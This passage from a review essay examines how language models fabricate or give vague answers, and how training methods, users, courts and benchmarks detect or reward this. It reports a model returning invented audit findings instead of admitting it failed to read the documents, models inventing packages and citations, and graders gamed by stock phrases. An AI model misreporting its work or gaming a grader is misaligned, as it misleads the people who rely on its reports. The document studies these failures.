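- 1/√j for a correct answer at level j, where level 1 is the most informative
- 0 for abstaining
- −1 for anything else

Suppose the levels for Varnholt are the exact date, the year and the decade. The conference-programme model would average about −1.00 for a date, −0.80 for a year and 0.42 for "in the 1950s". The obituary model would score 1 for the exact date and 0.58 for the decade. The same reward can therefore be highest for a coarse answer from the first model and an exact answer from the second. The sentence about her curiosity isn't on the list of correct answers, so it would score −1, or 0 if the grader mistook it for abstention. Under the reward that Kang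 and colleagues used for long answers, that sentence could have scored highest.

The next table shows how this training changed Llama 3.1 8B's answers to three sets of factual questions. The percentages are calculated from the precision and recall that Cohen and colleagues report.

| Questions | Right before | Wrong before | Right after | Wrong after | Abstained after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 53.5 | 46.5 | 47.2 | 20.1 | 32.7 |
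| PopQA | 38.5 | 61.5 | 35.9 | 18.9 | 45.2 |
| Natural Questions | 28.9 | 71.1 | 21.5 | 13.3 | 65.2 |

On a test with ranked answers like those in training, the model's accuracy rose from 61.1 to 74.8 and its informativeness score from 53.4 to 64.2. This fits Cohen and colleagues' conclusion that both can improve without a trade-off. On the questions in the table, however, there was a trade-off, though a favourable one. For every right answer the model lost, it gave about 4 fewer wrong answers on TriviaQA, 8 fewer on Natural Questions and 16 fewer on PopQA. But it lost a quarter of its right answers on Natural Questions, and a user who can easily check answers might prefer the untrained model.

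The training may also have made the models' answers too long. In a sample of 200 errors, 13% were answers much longer than the original model's. The researchers suspect the models had learned to treat length as a sign of informativeness.

### Giving a less specific answer instead

When a model abstains, the reader loses whatever partial knowledge the model has. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap*, asked ChatGPT several times when Mark Bils, a professor at the University of Rochester, was born. Its answers included 22 March, 19 May and 15 August 1958. Bils was born on 1 December 1958, so all three dates were wrong but the year was right.

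Yona and colleagues developed a method that samples several answers to a question and has a language model state what they have in common, or output "I don't know" if they share nothing meaningful. To test it, they built a set of 12,452 questions with correct answers at several levels of detail. For example, the correct answers for Fiona Lewis's birthplace are Westcliff-on-Sea, Essex and England.

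PaLM 2-M, a Google model, got about 50% of these questions wrong under ordinary decoding. Letting it abstain cut this to roughly 36%, with 20% abstentions and 5% coarse but correct answers. Combining samples cut the errors about as much, with only 7% abstentions and 20% coarse correct answers. However, these figures imply that combining samples also reduced exact correct answers from about 45% to 37%. Leaving aside the benefit of fewer errors, it makes the answers more informative overall only if a coarse answer is worth more than about half as much as an exact one.

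Coarse answers were especially useful for obscure subjects. With the larger PaLM 2-L, accuracy on exact answers fell steeply as subjects became less well known, but accuracy levelled off when correct answers at any level of detail were counted. Yona and colleagues acknowledge that some of the correct coarse answers may be guesses. A model could answer "Russia" for anyone with a Russian-sounding name and often be right.

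### Backing off with a guarantee

*Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) presents a way to choose how general an answer should be. The method relies on specific claims implying more general ones. If Abraham Lincoln was born at Sinking Spring Farm, he was also born in Kentucky. Making a claim more general can therefore turn a false answer into a true one, but it never makes a true answer false.

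Conformal back-off uses a small set of questions whose answers people have checked. For each question, it finds the lowest confidence threshold at which the remaining answer is entirely correct and stays correct at every stricter threshold. Suppose there are 50 questions and the developer wants answers to be correct at least 80% of the time. The method sorts the 50 thresholds from lowest to highest and uses the 41st, because 80% of 51 is 40.8, which rounds up to 41. An answer to a new question of the same kind then has at least an 80% chance of being entirely correct. That chance is an average over questions, so the rate for hard ones may be lower.

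In their experiments, Mohri and Hashimoto deleted claims rather than making them more general. The share of GPT-4's biographies with no false claim rose from about 25% to 80%, and about half the claims remained. GPT-4 had given a date and place of birth for the Canadian journalist Michael Valpy, and the filtered version left out both. The guarantee doesn't prevent the method from deleting too much, because an empty answer counts as correct. They warn that the threshold may be so strict that little or nothing is left.

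Jiang, Liu and Van Durme (2025) point out in *Conformal Linguistic Calibration* that deletion works worst when the answer is a single fact. Instead of deleting claims, they group a model's sampled answers into sets of increasing size and have a language model write one claim to cover each set. If the question is when Brexit happened, a set that starts with 2020 would add 2019 before 2016, even if the model gave 2016 more often, because nearby years are easier to describe in one phrase. They use answers checked for correctness to decide how large the set must be, and treat "I don't know" as a claim that covers every possibility.

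*When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* describes a method for making doubtful claims in a long answer less specific instead of deleting them. The model writes a series of less specific versions of each doubtful claim, rates its confidence in each version, and keeps the most specific one that scores above a threshold. For example, Google's chatbot Bard wrongly claimed in 2023 that the James Webb Space Telescope took the "very first pictures" of a planet outside our solar system. Without "very first", the claim would have been true and still informative. Across five models and two sets of questions, the method kept more information than deletion at the same error rate, and improved a combined measure of error rate and information kept by up to 35.6%.

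Deleting claims can also damage those that remain, for example when a step in a calculation depends on a deleted one. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) avoids this by steering the model towards high-confidence answers during generation. This method met its accuracy targets with more useful answers than deleting claims afterwards, especially where claims depended on one another.

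### Widening a birth date

The conference-programme model can use the same approach for Varnholt. Suppose it assigns 12% probability to 1952, its most likely year, and spreads the rest over nearby years. Each answer in the table covers all the dates in the answer above it.

| Answer | Model's confidence | Specificity in bits |
|---|---|---|
| An exact date in 1952 | 0.03% | 15.2 |
| "In 1952" | 12% | 6.6 |
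| "Between 1951 and 1953" | 34% | 5.1 |
| "Between 1950 and 1954" | 56% | 4.3 |
| "In the 1950s" | 90% | 3.3 |
| "Between 1945 and 1959" | 99% | 2.7 |
| "In the twentieth century" | 100% | 0 |

If the threshold is 85%, the model widens its answer to "in the 1950s". At 50% it could stop at "between 1950 and 1954", and at 95% it would have to continue to "between 1945 and 1959". Widening helps only up to a point. Confidence multiplied by specificity rises from 0.8 bits for the year to 3.0 for the decade, then falls to 2.7 for the fifteen-year range. The rule also depends on the model being well calibrated, since one that is right only 60% of the time when it reports 90% confidence would stop widening too early. This is why Mohri and Hashimoto, and Jiang, Liu and Van Durme, set their thresholds using checked answers.

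### When a coarse answer becomes generic

Yona and colleagues call an answer trivial if someone could give it without seeing the name in the question. "Earth" is a trivial answer to "Where was Fiona Lewis born?" because it fits anyone. Their dataset included a few such answers, such as "a music label" for a question about which music label represents a singer. By this test, "in the 1950s" is informative to a reader who knows only Varnholt's name, while "in the twentieth century" is close to generic for a modern scientist.

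How informative an answer is also depends on the wording of the question and the reader's purpose. If a user asks when Varnholt was born and mentions that she finished her doctorate in 1979, "probably in the 1950s" mostly repeats what the question already implied. Knowing the decade is enough to place her among her contemporaries, but it doesn't help someone plan a birthday event.

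## What do users and deploying organisations notice?

A user who asks when Varnholt was born and reads "She was born on 17 September 1946" can't tell from the sentence that the model invented the date, because a correct answer would look the same. The user would need another source, such as the obituary, and someone who had the obituary would have had little reason to ask. A user who remembers the question can see without another source that the sentence about her curiosity gives no date.

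Generic text is harder to notice when the user doesn't know what a good answer would contain. Suppose a patient asks whether two medicines are safe together, and the model replies that interactions depend on many factors and that it is important to follow the label. The patient may take this for caution. If the usual advice is to take the two medicines four hours apart, the patient can't tell from the reply that this advice is missing. If the model had said it didn't know whether the medicines interact, the patient would have had a reason to ask a pharmacist.

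### How readers judge a confident answer

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers et al., 2025) measures the "calibration gap", the difference between users' confidence in a model's answers and the model's own confidence. GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o answered exam and trivia questions and explained their answers. Participants read the explanations and estimated how likely each answer was to be right. The researchers used the probability the model had assigned to its answer as the measure of its confidence.

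Participants who read the models' ordinary explanations overestimated how often the answers were right. The models' own probabilities also separated right answers from wrong ones better than participants did. When the researchers reworded the explanations to reflect those probabilities, for example by expressing doubt where the probability was low, participants improved on both measures. The models are now old, but the finding is mainly about readers, who still can't see a model's probabilities unless the wording conveys them.

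Longer explanations also made participants more confident, even though the extra length didn't make the answers more accurate. Generic padding around an invented claim may therefore make readers trust the claim more, but the experiment didn't test that combination.

The wording of a model's hedge also affects how much users rely on its answers. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), Sunnie Kim and colleagues had 404 people answer medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the engine's answers opened with a first-person phrase such as "I'm not sure, but", participants agreed with it less often and got more questions right. An impersonal phrase such as "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant. Models seldom include such phrases unprompted. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), Kaitlyn Zhou and colleagues found that people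 relied heavily on a model's answers whether or not the model marked them as certain.

Kabir and colleagues looked at both failures in *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?* (2024), which examined ChatGPT's answers to 517 questions from a programming forum. They judged 52% of the answers to contain wrong information and 77% to be wordy. Participants in a small user study still preferred ChatGPT's answers to human ones 35% of the time, because the answers seemed thorough and well written. They overlooked the wrong information 39% of the time. Developers have long since replaced the model, so the error rates may be out of date, but the participants' reasons suggest that readers can mistake wordiness for thoroughness.

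### Invented citations in court filings

Courts expose fabrication more reliably than most readers do, because the other side has a reason to look up every case a lawyer cites. The best-known example is *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury claim against an airline in New York. *AI Hallucination Cases*, Charlotin's online database of such decisions, records that the claimant's lawyers cited at least six court decisions that ChatGPT had made up, complete with quotations. When the airline's lawyers and the court questioned the citations, the claimant's lawyers submitted copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also generated. In June 2023 the judge fined them and their firm $5,000.

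Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, keeps a database of cases in which a court has found or implied that someone relied on invented material. It also includes some cases in which the use of AI was alleged but not confirmed. The database held an estimated 712 decisions in late December 2025, about 90% of them from that year, according to *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (Bloomberg Government, 2025). The database itself listed 1,455 on 17 May 2026, and *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reported 2,334 by 23 November. A separate British tracker reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases in October, according to *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026).

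The number of new cases seems to be falling. Robert gives 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the first eight weeks or so of the fourth. Some of this fall may disappear as Charlotin finds more cases. The quarterly figures add up to 1,390, but the database grew by about 1,620 between late December and late November. The difference is presumably older decisions that Charlotin found late, and the most recent quarters are the most likely to be incomplete.

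Charlotin attributes most of the decline to better models and tools, and tests of the models support him. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, repeated 50 well-known experiments on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. In one of the original experiments, in 2023, Walters and Wilder asked ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, for short literature reviews and tried to find every work it cited. They found that 55% of the citations were fake. Given the same prompts, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 rarely invented a citation, though some other models still did. Turner (2026), in a blog post about the study, *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, describes the rate for the leading models as at or approaching zero.

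Queen and Zou classify the original finding as "expired", meaning that no more than a fifth of the effect remains in their trend across models. They classify two related problems, invented software packages and hallucinations about niche subjects, as weakened but still present. Questions about an obscure hydrologist like Varnholt fall into the niche group, so the progress on citations doesn't show that models have stopped inventing facts about people like him.

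Court cases have fallen much less than the newest models' error rates. Courts often rule months after a filing, and not everyone uses the newest models. More people are also using AI for legal work. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a survey in which 96% of summer associates at law firms said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. Hicks also notes that most of the people in Charlotin's cases were representing themselves, often because they couldn't get a lawyer. They are less likely than lawyers to know how to look up a citation.

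The database can't provide an error rate, because it counts only the fabrications that a court noticed and nobody knows how many filings contain AI-written text. Charlotin told Robert that there aren't that many cases, all things considered. The cases are also easier to trace to a person than to a model. According to Social Science Space, the record didn't identify the model in most incidents up to mid-December 2025, so a developer could learn little from them about which of its models was at fault.

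Fabrications last longer where no opponent is checking. A study led from Columbia University found that the rate of fabricated references in biomedical papers had risen more than twelvefold since 2023, according to The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn*. Many were in review articles, which doctors use to write clinical guidelines. In *I wrote The Future of Truth and then found to my alarm*, Rosenbaum (2026) reports finding 26 quotations that didn't hold up in his book, after five rounds of editing and more than 4,000 tracked changes. An editor who reads for sense and style will let through an invented quotation that fits the argument. *A major KPMG report on AI was found to be chock-full of* (Hale, 2026) describes hallucinations in a report from the accounting firm.

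### Invented code that runs

An organisation that deploys a model sees many answers at once, along with error logs, complaints and bills. Software should be the easiest output to check from these records, because faulty code often fails when run. *Refusing the Impossible* (Dasu, Kundu and Tan, 2026) shows how much such a check would miss.

The researchers wrote 270 programming requests that nobody could fulfil, and 91 similar ones that a programmer could. Some of the impossible requests asked for a package (ready-made code that programmers download from a public registry) that doesn't exist. Others asked for something mathematically impossible, such as counting the distinct items in a stream of any length with a fixed amount of memory. The researchers gave all 361 requests to 17 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and a language model judged the responses.

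On the impossible requests, the models wrote code with no real basis 54% of the time and refused 31% of the time. The other 15% of the time, they gave sound answers, such as code that corrected a misspelled package name. The table divides the baseless responses by what the model did and gives the share of each kind that would run.

| What the model did | Share of baseless responses | Share of these that would run |
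|---|---|---|
| Wrote the code with no warning | 66% | 31% |
| Warned of a problem, then wrote the code anyway | 19% | 59% |
| Solved a different task without mentioning it | 13% | 88% |
| Gave placeholders, repeated text or no answer | 1.5% | 15% |

In 43% of the baseless responses, the code would run and the only error was a false claim in a comment, a function name or the explanation. A test that only runs the code would miss all of these errors. About 21% of the baseless responses had this kind of error and carried no warning. Another 47% would fail because they install, import or call something that doesn't exist.

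Those failures are visible only until someone publishes code under the invented name. When asked to use "dotenv-vault-lite", a package that doesn't exist, 16 of the 17 models went along with the request. DeepSeek-V3.2 supplied an install command, a list of options and a security tip. A developer who runs that command gets an error message, unless an attacker has noticed that models invent the name and has published harmful code under it, which security researchers call "slopsquatting". In that case, the command installs the attacker's code.

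The models usually detected requests that looked odd. They accepted a misspelled package name 14% of the time, but a plausible invented JavaScript package 94% of the time. Wording also mattered. Requests for an example for internal documentation led to baseless code 64% of the time, compared with 43% for requests from someone learning the language. This comparison is rough because each request appeared in only one wording. If it holds, a company that automatically turns work tickets into prompts will get more fabrication than one whose staff ask questions in a chat window.

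MiniMax-M3 had the lowest rate of baseless code, at 23%, but on 28 of the 361 requests it used its whole output allowance on reasoning and never answered. A deployer would easily see these failures in its records, as timeouts and wasted spending. A model that invented a package instead would look cheaper and more reliable until someone tried to use the code. Zhou and colleagues found that avoidance almost disappeared in GPT-4, which would also make failures harder to notice, because a deployer can count unanswered questions far more easily than wrong answers.

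The 66% figure is approximate, because the judge agreed with human labels on the type of behaviour only 67% of the time. The 43% figure is more reliable, because a human check of whether the code would run agreed with the judge on 29 of 30 responses. None of the rates measures ordinary coding work, because the requests were traps. Some of the models also date from 2023, and the study included no closed commercial models. On the requests that a programmer could fulfil, 5% of responses contained invented material.

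### A document audit that invented its findings

Some organisations use a language model to check documents or another model's work. If the checking model fabricates, quality control itself introduces false information. Parekh, Ravinder and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Auditors Fabricate* by planting errors in academic papers about supply chains and medicine. In each paper they put a misspelling, a reversed claim (such as "improvements" changed to "deteriorations") and an absurd phrase (such as "dolphin choir" in place of "supply chain"). They then asked Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro to find the errors.

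| Documents | Planted errors | Found |
|---|---|---|
| 2, one at a time | 6 | 3 (50%) |
| 10, in batches of 7 and 3 | 30 | 18 (60%) |
| 48, in six batches of 8 | 144 | 4 (2.8%) |

In the last test, Gemini failed to process the papers but, instead of reporting this, returned a table in the requested format, with page numbers, supposed original wording and reasons. The errors it listed included "telepathic squirrel" and "quantum-powered toaster", which appear in none of the papers but imitate the style of the absurd phrases it was meant to find. A manager who saw only the tables could not have distinguished this audit from the earlier ones.

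Parekh and colleagues attribute the collapse to scale, but this is a weak explanation because the batches of 8 papers were barely larger than the batch of 7, in which Gemini found 15 of 21 errors. The researchers gave Gemini web addresses instead of the papers' text, and they acknowledge that it may have failed to open them. If so, Gemini had nothing to audit and still reported findings, which is a clear case of confident fabrication. The study covers one model and one run of each test, so it shows that this can happen but not how often.

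The invented findings were easy to expose because each one claimed that particular words appeared in a particular paper, which a simple text search could disprove. If Gemini had instead given a generic reply, such as that the papers were broadly sound but would benefit from careful proofreading, the manager would have had no words to search for and would have learned just as little about the planted errors.

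The search catches false findings but not missed errors. Even in the two smaller tests, Gemini missed half of the misspellings and half of the reversed claims, compared with a quarter of the absurd phrases. A reversed claim reads naturally, so a human reader is likely to miss it too.

### Why generic output goes unreported

A fabricated claim can cause a particular person a specific loss. Air Canada's chatbot misled a customer about bereavement fares, an incident that *New sources of inaccuracy* lists among the documented consequences of AI hallucinations. The customer complained about a specific statement and had a screenshot of it, so anyone could compare it with the different policy on the airline's website. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible.

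If the chatbot had replied that fares depend on individual circumstances, the reply would have been true and the customer would have had little to complain about. He would probably have searched the website or telephoned. In the airline's records, it could have looked as if the chatbot had resolved his question.

Complaints can mislead a deployer. Suppose a company's assistant answers 100,000 questions a month. In 100 answers it invents a policy, and 10 of those customers complain. In another 10,000 it gives a generic reply that wastes three minutes of the customer's time, and none of those customers complains. The generic replies waste 500 hours a month, but the company would conclude from its complaints that fabrication is its only problem.

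The best-known attempt to measure the effects of empty text inside companies is a 2025 survey by BetterUp Labs and Stanford's Social Media Lab. Niederhoffer, Rosen Kellerman and colleagues reported it in the *Harvard Business Review* article *AI-Generated "Workslop" Is Destroying Productivity*. They define "workslop" as AI-generated work that looks good but lacks the substance to move a task forward. Of 1,150 full-time US employees, 40% said they had received some in the previous month. They estimated that workslop made up 15.4% of the work content they received, and that each instance took them nearly two hours to deal with.

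The researchers used the employees' salaries to estimate a cost of $186 a month for each person affected, and more than $9 million a year in lost productivity for a company with 10,000 workers. These figures need caution, partly because BetterUp sells coaching to employers and so has a commercial interest in the problem. The respondents also judged for themselves whether a colleague had used AI and how much time they had lost, and the survey didn't measure how long people spend on poor work written by humans. "Workslop" is also broader than generic output, since a report full of invented figures could qualify.

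The survey is more useful as evidence of how such text goes unreported. Only about a third of workslop recipients said they had told a colleague or manager. The rest presumably rewrote it, asked the sender what it meant or ignored it, none of which leaves a record that an organisation would connect to its AI system. About half of the recipients thought less of the sender's ability, so part of the blame falls on a colleague instead of the model.

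Chatbot users complain about empty text, but in general terms. The AI Downside's *'It Answers in Poetry Now'* (2026) collects a week of Reddit posts in which users of Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT describe answers that bury a single line of information under paragraphs of jargon. They describe a decline in style across many answers, which a developer can't correct the way it could correct a wrong fare. The AI Downside exists to document AI's faults and chose the posts for that purpose, so they are evidence of how users complain, but not of how common the problem is.

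A company that received such a complaint would also struggle to settle it. Anyone can check whether a citation exists by looking it up, but even professional editors often disagree about whether a passage is slop. To show that an answer was generic, someone must work out what a better one would have included, which takes about as much knowledge as writing it. Users who have that knowledge seldom need to ask, and those who lack it may use the assistant less. The company can't tell from its records whether those users were dissatisfied or had fewer questions.

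## What do benchmarks and automatic graders reward or miss?

An organisation that can't judge its assistant from complaints can test it on questions with known answers. The scoring method determines what the test reveals. The table below applies several common scoring methods to the five answers about Varnholt's birth date.

Plain accuracy gives one point for the exact date and nothing for any other reply. The next score also takes off a point for a wrong answer. Factual precision is the share of an answer's claims that the evidence supports, and recall is the share of the relevant facts that the answer includes. F1 combines the two:

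F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose the grader's list of relevant facts has three entries: the decade, the year and the day of her birth. Suppose the grader also accepts the sentence about her curiosity as true.

| Answer | Plain accuracy | Accuracy with penalty | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 | 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Fabricated | 0 | −1 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
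| Generic | 0 | 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Abstaining | 0 | 0 | No claims | 0% | 0% |
| Coarse but informative | 0 | 0 | 100% | 33% | 50% |

Plain accuracy gives every answer except the exact date the same low score. Penalizing wrong answers separates out the fabricated date, but "in the 1950s", "I don't know" and the generic sentence still tie. The generic sentence gets full marks for precision but the lowest F1, tied with the fabricated date. Only precision and recall reported side by side distinguish all five answers, and even then the result depends on the list of facts. If the full date were the only entry, "in the 1950s" would have zero recall and score the same as the generic sentence.

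### AA-Omniscience and its two scores

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from the testing company Artificial Analysis, scores accuracy with a penalty for wrong answers. The first version had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health, business and software engineering. A program built on GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources and filtered out those that were ambiguous or too easy. Each question has a short, exact answer, such as a name, a date or a number. The models have no web access and are instructed to reply with just the answer. They are also told that admitting ignorance is better than being wrong.

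Another language model grades each reply as correct, partial, incorrect or not attempted. The net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones, so it runs from −100 to 100. A model that is wrong as often as it is right gets 0, and so does one that never answers. With this penalty of one point, guessing pays only above 50% confidence. The benchmark also reports a hallucination rate:

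incorrect / (incorrect + partial + not attempted)

Like the similar measure that Zhou and colleagues used, this rate covers only the questions that a model failed to answer correctly.

In December 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) listed Claude Fable 5.2 first for both net score (67) and accuracy (79%). Two Gemini 4 models had the lowest hallucination rates, at 4%. LFM3-1.7B, which has only 1.7 billion parameters, was next at 8%.

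Liquid AI's announcement of its model, *Introducing LFM3* (2026), reports that LFM3-1.7B had an accuracy of 7.07% on the benchmark's public questions, so the model's knowledge doesn't explain this position. The table compares it with Fable 5.2 and Qwen3.5-4B, another small model that Liquid AI tested. The percentages of incorrect and other replies are calculated from the published scores.

| Model | Correct | Incorrect | Partial or not attempted | Net score | Hallucination rate |
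|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 12% | 9% | 67 | About 57% |
| LFM3-1.7B | 7% | 7% | 86% | 0.5 | 7% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 16% | 73% | 11% | −57 | 86% |
| A model that never answers | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0 | 0% |

The published figures for Fable 5.2 are rounded, so its true hallucination rate could be anywhere from 51 to 63%, which is still many times LFM3-1.7B's. But a user has far more reason to trust Fable 5.2, because 13% of its replies graded correct or incorrect were wrong, compared with 48% of LFM3-1.7B's. The small model's hallucination rate is low because it leaves nearly every question unanswered. This is still a strength compared with Qwen3.5-4B, which gets more than twice as many answers right but answers nearly three-quarters of the questions wrongly. A low rate may also suit a model that can pass questions to a search tool. Artificial Analysis showed the same pattern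 in an earlier version of the results page, where another tiny model, MiniCPM5-1B, had the lowest hallucination rate, at 1%.

The scores were much lower when the benchmark appeared in November 2025. The launch announcement, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025), reported that all but three models gave more wrong answers than right ones. Claude 4.1 Opus came first with a net score of 4.8 and an accuracy of 36%. GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, was slightly more accurate, at 39%, but had a hallucination rate of 81%. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that a model that declined every question would have come fourth out of 36. They suggest halving the penalty in a future version, though such a model would still score 0.

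Artificial Analysis has since removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. The top net score still rose from 4.8 to 67, though the two figures aren't directly comparable because the questions changed. The hallucination rate doesn't reflect this progress. Claude 4.1 Opus had a rate of 48%, a little below the range for Fable 5.2, even though it got about 31% of the questions wrong, compared with about 12% for Fable 5.2. As a model learns more, the questions it still fails become fewer and harder, and the rate measures only its behavior on those questions.

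### How the grader treats a vague answer

The grading instructions in the 2025 paper define a partial answer as one that is "accurate and nearly complete but not at the correct level of detail". One question asks for the energy content of coal coke to one decimal place. The right answer is 24.8, and "25" counts as partial. Another asks which version of the NumPy software first included a feature. The right answer is 1.5.0, and "1.5" counts as incorrect because version numbers must match exactly. An answer that isn't specific enough can therefore lose either no points or a full point.

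The instructions also treat excess detail inconsistently. An answer of "100.2 million" counts as correct when the reference answer is 100 million, but "28.1 million" counts as partial when the reference is 28 million.

"Probably in the 1950s" is accurate but hardly "nearly complete", so a grader might call it partial or incorrect. No category is meant for the sentence about Varnholt's curiosity. The closest is "not attempted", which covers replies that leave the answer out, but also a reply that admits ignorance and then suggests two names, one of them right.

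On AA-Omniscience, partial and unattempted answers both score 0, and both lower the hallucination rate because they count in its denominator but not its numerator. A model could reduce its rate to zero by replacing every wrong answer with a platitude, but in practice the instruction to reply with just the answer leaves little room for platitudes. The benchmark is therefore a good test of whether a model invents an answer or abstains, but it provides very little evidence about whether the model gives vague answers.

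### True claims that say nothing

Longer answers need a different kind of grader. The best known is FActScore, which Min and colleagues introduced in 2023 for biographies. A language model splits a biography into claims that each state one fact and checks each claim against Wikipedia. The score measures factual precision, the percentage of claims that Wikipedia supports.

A model can raise its FActScore without knowing anything more. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *CORE*, point out that a biography of Joe Biden that repeated "Biden is a human" ten times would get a perfect score. To see how far this could go, they fine-tuned Mistral-7B and GPT-2, a much weaker model from 2019, to write two kinds of bad biography. One kind consisted of obvious facts, and the other repeated a few easy facts in different words. The table gives the average FActScore for each, before and after they added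 a filter called Core.

| Biographies | FActScore | FActScore with Core |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral, ordinary | 54.0% | 49.6% |
| Mistral, obvious facts | 83.0% | 36.2% |
| Mistral, repeated facts | 78.0% | 21.9% |
| GPT-2, obvious facts | 82.2% | 0.7% |
| GPT-2, repeated facts | 35.4% | 5.4% |

GPT-2 scored 28 percentage points higher with statements that are true of almost anyone than Mistral did with ordinary biographies. Repetition helped GPT-2 less, probably because a model must first produce at least one true fact about the person to repeat.

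Empty sentences can also hide errors. The researchers took ordinary biographies, falsified about half of the supported claims, and then added sentences from the fine-tuned models. With enough of these additions, the falsified biographies got higher FActScores than the originals, but this never happened when Core was used.

Core works between the splitting and the checking. It starts from a list of statements that would be true of anyone the question could be about, such as that the person exists, breathes or is famous. It removes claims that follow from these statements, and gives each remaining claim a weight:

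weight = −log P(claim given the statement that makes it most likely)

A surprising claim has a low probability and so a high weight. Core then selects the set of claims with the greatest total weight in which no claim implies another. Only these claims go to the fact-checker. The weighting was inspired by the formula that Li and colleagues used to penalise stock replies such as "I don't know".

Suppose a model writes, "Edda Varnholt was a person. She was born. She was born in the twentieth century. She was born on 17 September 1946." The date is wrong but the other three claims are true, so FActScore gives 75%. Core removes the first two claims because they are true of anyone. It also removes the century, because the exact date implies it and is more surprising. That leaves only the false date, so the score falls to 0%.

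The filter also made a large difference on medical questions, where the researchers checked answers against web searches. It lowered the score for answers full of obvious facts from 83.6% to 4.2%, and the score for ordinary answers from 83.4% to 71.3%.

Core still measures only precision, so an answer consisting of one true, surprising claim scores 100%, however much it leaves out. The filter also depends on its list of obvious statements. The sentence about Varnholt's curiosity doesn't follow from the fact that she existed or breathed, so it could pass as informative unless the list included a similar statement about scientists. Gaps like this may be one reason Mistral's obvious biographies still scored 36.2%.

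### Stock phrases that raise the score

FActScore overrates obvious claims, but they are at least true claims about the subject. Some automatic graders also give higher scores to phrases that make no claim about the subject. Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, tested six graders that compare a summary with its source document. They built the phrase "the document discusses" from word pairs typical of high-scoring summaries, and also wrote a sentence asserting that the summary follows from the document.

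When the researchers replaced whole summaries with one of these phrases, scores from four of the graders rose by more than 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. Adding a phrase to the end of an existing summary raised scores by 0.1 to 0.15, about as much as correcting the summary's factual errors did. In an example the researchers chose for its large effect, MiniCheck, a model trained for fact-checking, gave 0.005 to a claim that water has a "structural memory". Adding "The document discusses" after the claim raised the score to 0.49.

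Like the reward models that score vague answers higher, these graders seem to have learned to reward surface features that often accompany good text. The phrases hardly affected GPT-4o-mini, which the researchers prompted to rate each summary. The researchers also gave it documents from ConflictBank, an existing dataset that includes Wikipedia articles rewritten to contradict well-known facts. In 3% of these cases, it rated a summary that was true in the real world but unsupported by the document above one that the document supported. It made the equivalent error in 0.2% of cases with unaltered documents. A grader that relies on its own knowledge instead of the document may accept a claim that has no grounding in the document. All six graders date from 2024 or earlier, and FActScore was not among them.

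### Counting what an answer leaves out

A grader can discourage short or empty answers by measuring recall as well as precision, but it is hard to decide how many facts, and which ones, an answer should contain. F1@K, a measure from 2024, sets a target number of facts, K. An answer's recall is the number of its supported claims divided by K, capped at 100%.

Suppose K is 20 and two models each write a biography of Varnholt. The first makes 5 claims, all of them supported. Its precision is 100% and its recall is 5/20, or 25%, so its F1@20 is

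2 × 1.00 × 0.25 / (1.00 + 0.25) = 40%

The second biography makes 24 claims, 18 supported and 6 invented. Its precision is 75%, its recall is 18/20, or 90%, and its F1@20 is 82%. The biography with six inventions therefore gets the higher F1@K score, but it may be the wrong choice for a reader who can't tell which six claims are invented.

The claims also don't have to be informative, so twenty obvious, true claims about Varnholt would score 100%. In the Core experiments, SAFE, a checker that verifies claims through web searches, rated 84.8% of the claims in the biographies made of obvious facts as supported, and 61.7% of those in the ordinary biographies. SAFE would therefore count most of the obvious claims towards K.

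The choice of K is also a problem. *Beyond Precision* (Jafari, Allan and Iyyer, 2026) objects that researchers have set K at the median number of claims that a group of models produced. The right number depends on what the user asked. A question about a birth date needs one fact, while a full biography may need fifty.

### Weighting claims by importance

In *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others*, Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues (2025) tested whether graders detect when an answer lacks the one fact the user asked for. They had GPT-4o answer 6,733 questions with a paragraph each, then make two altered copies of each answer, one with the most important piece of information removed and one with it falsified. When the question was which tribe Geronimo belonged to, the original answer named the Apache. The copy with the tribe removed still described him as a respected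 warrior and a symbol of resistance.

To address this, the researchers had GPT-4o label each claim in an answer as vital, okay or less important, and calculated precision for the vital claims only. They measured recall against a list of vital facts taken from reference documents. The table gives the averages for questions with a single right answer.

| Version of the answer | FActScore | Precision, vital claims | Recall, vital facts |
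|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 82.6% | 72.8% | 52.4% |
| Key fact removed | 82.8% | 72.2% | 27.5% |
| Key fact falsified | 76.6% | 48.7% | 36.7% |

Removing the key fact had almost no effect on FActScore. It also had little effect on the precision of vital claims, because a missing claim can't be found false, but it cut recall nearly in half. Falsifying the fact lowered both precision and recall. Precision and recall together can therefore separate answers that invent the key fact from answers that leave it out, at least on average over many questions.

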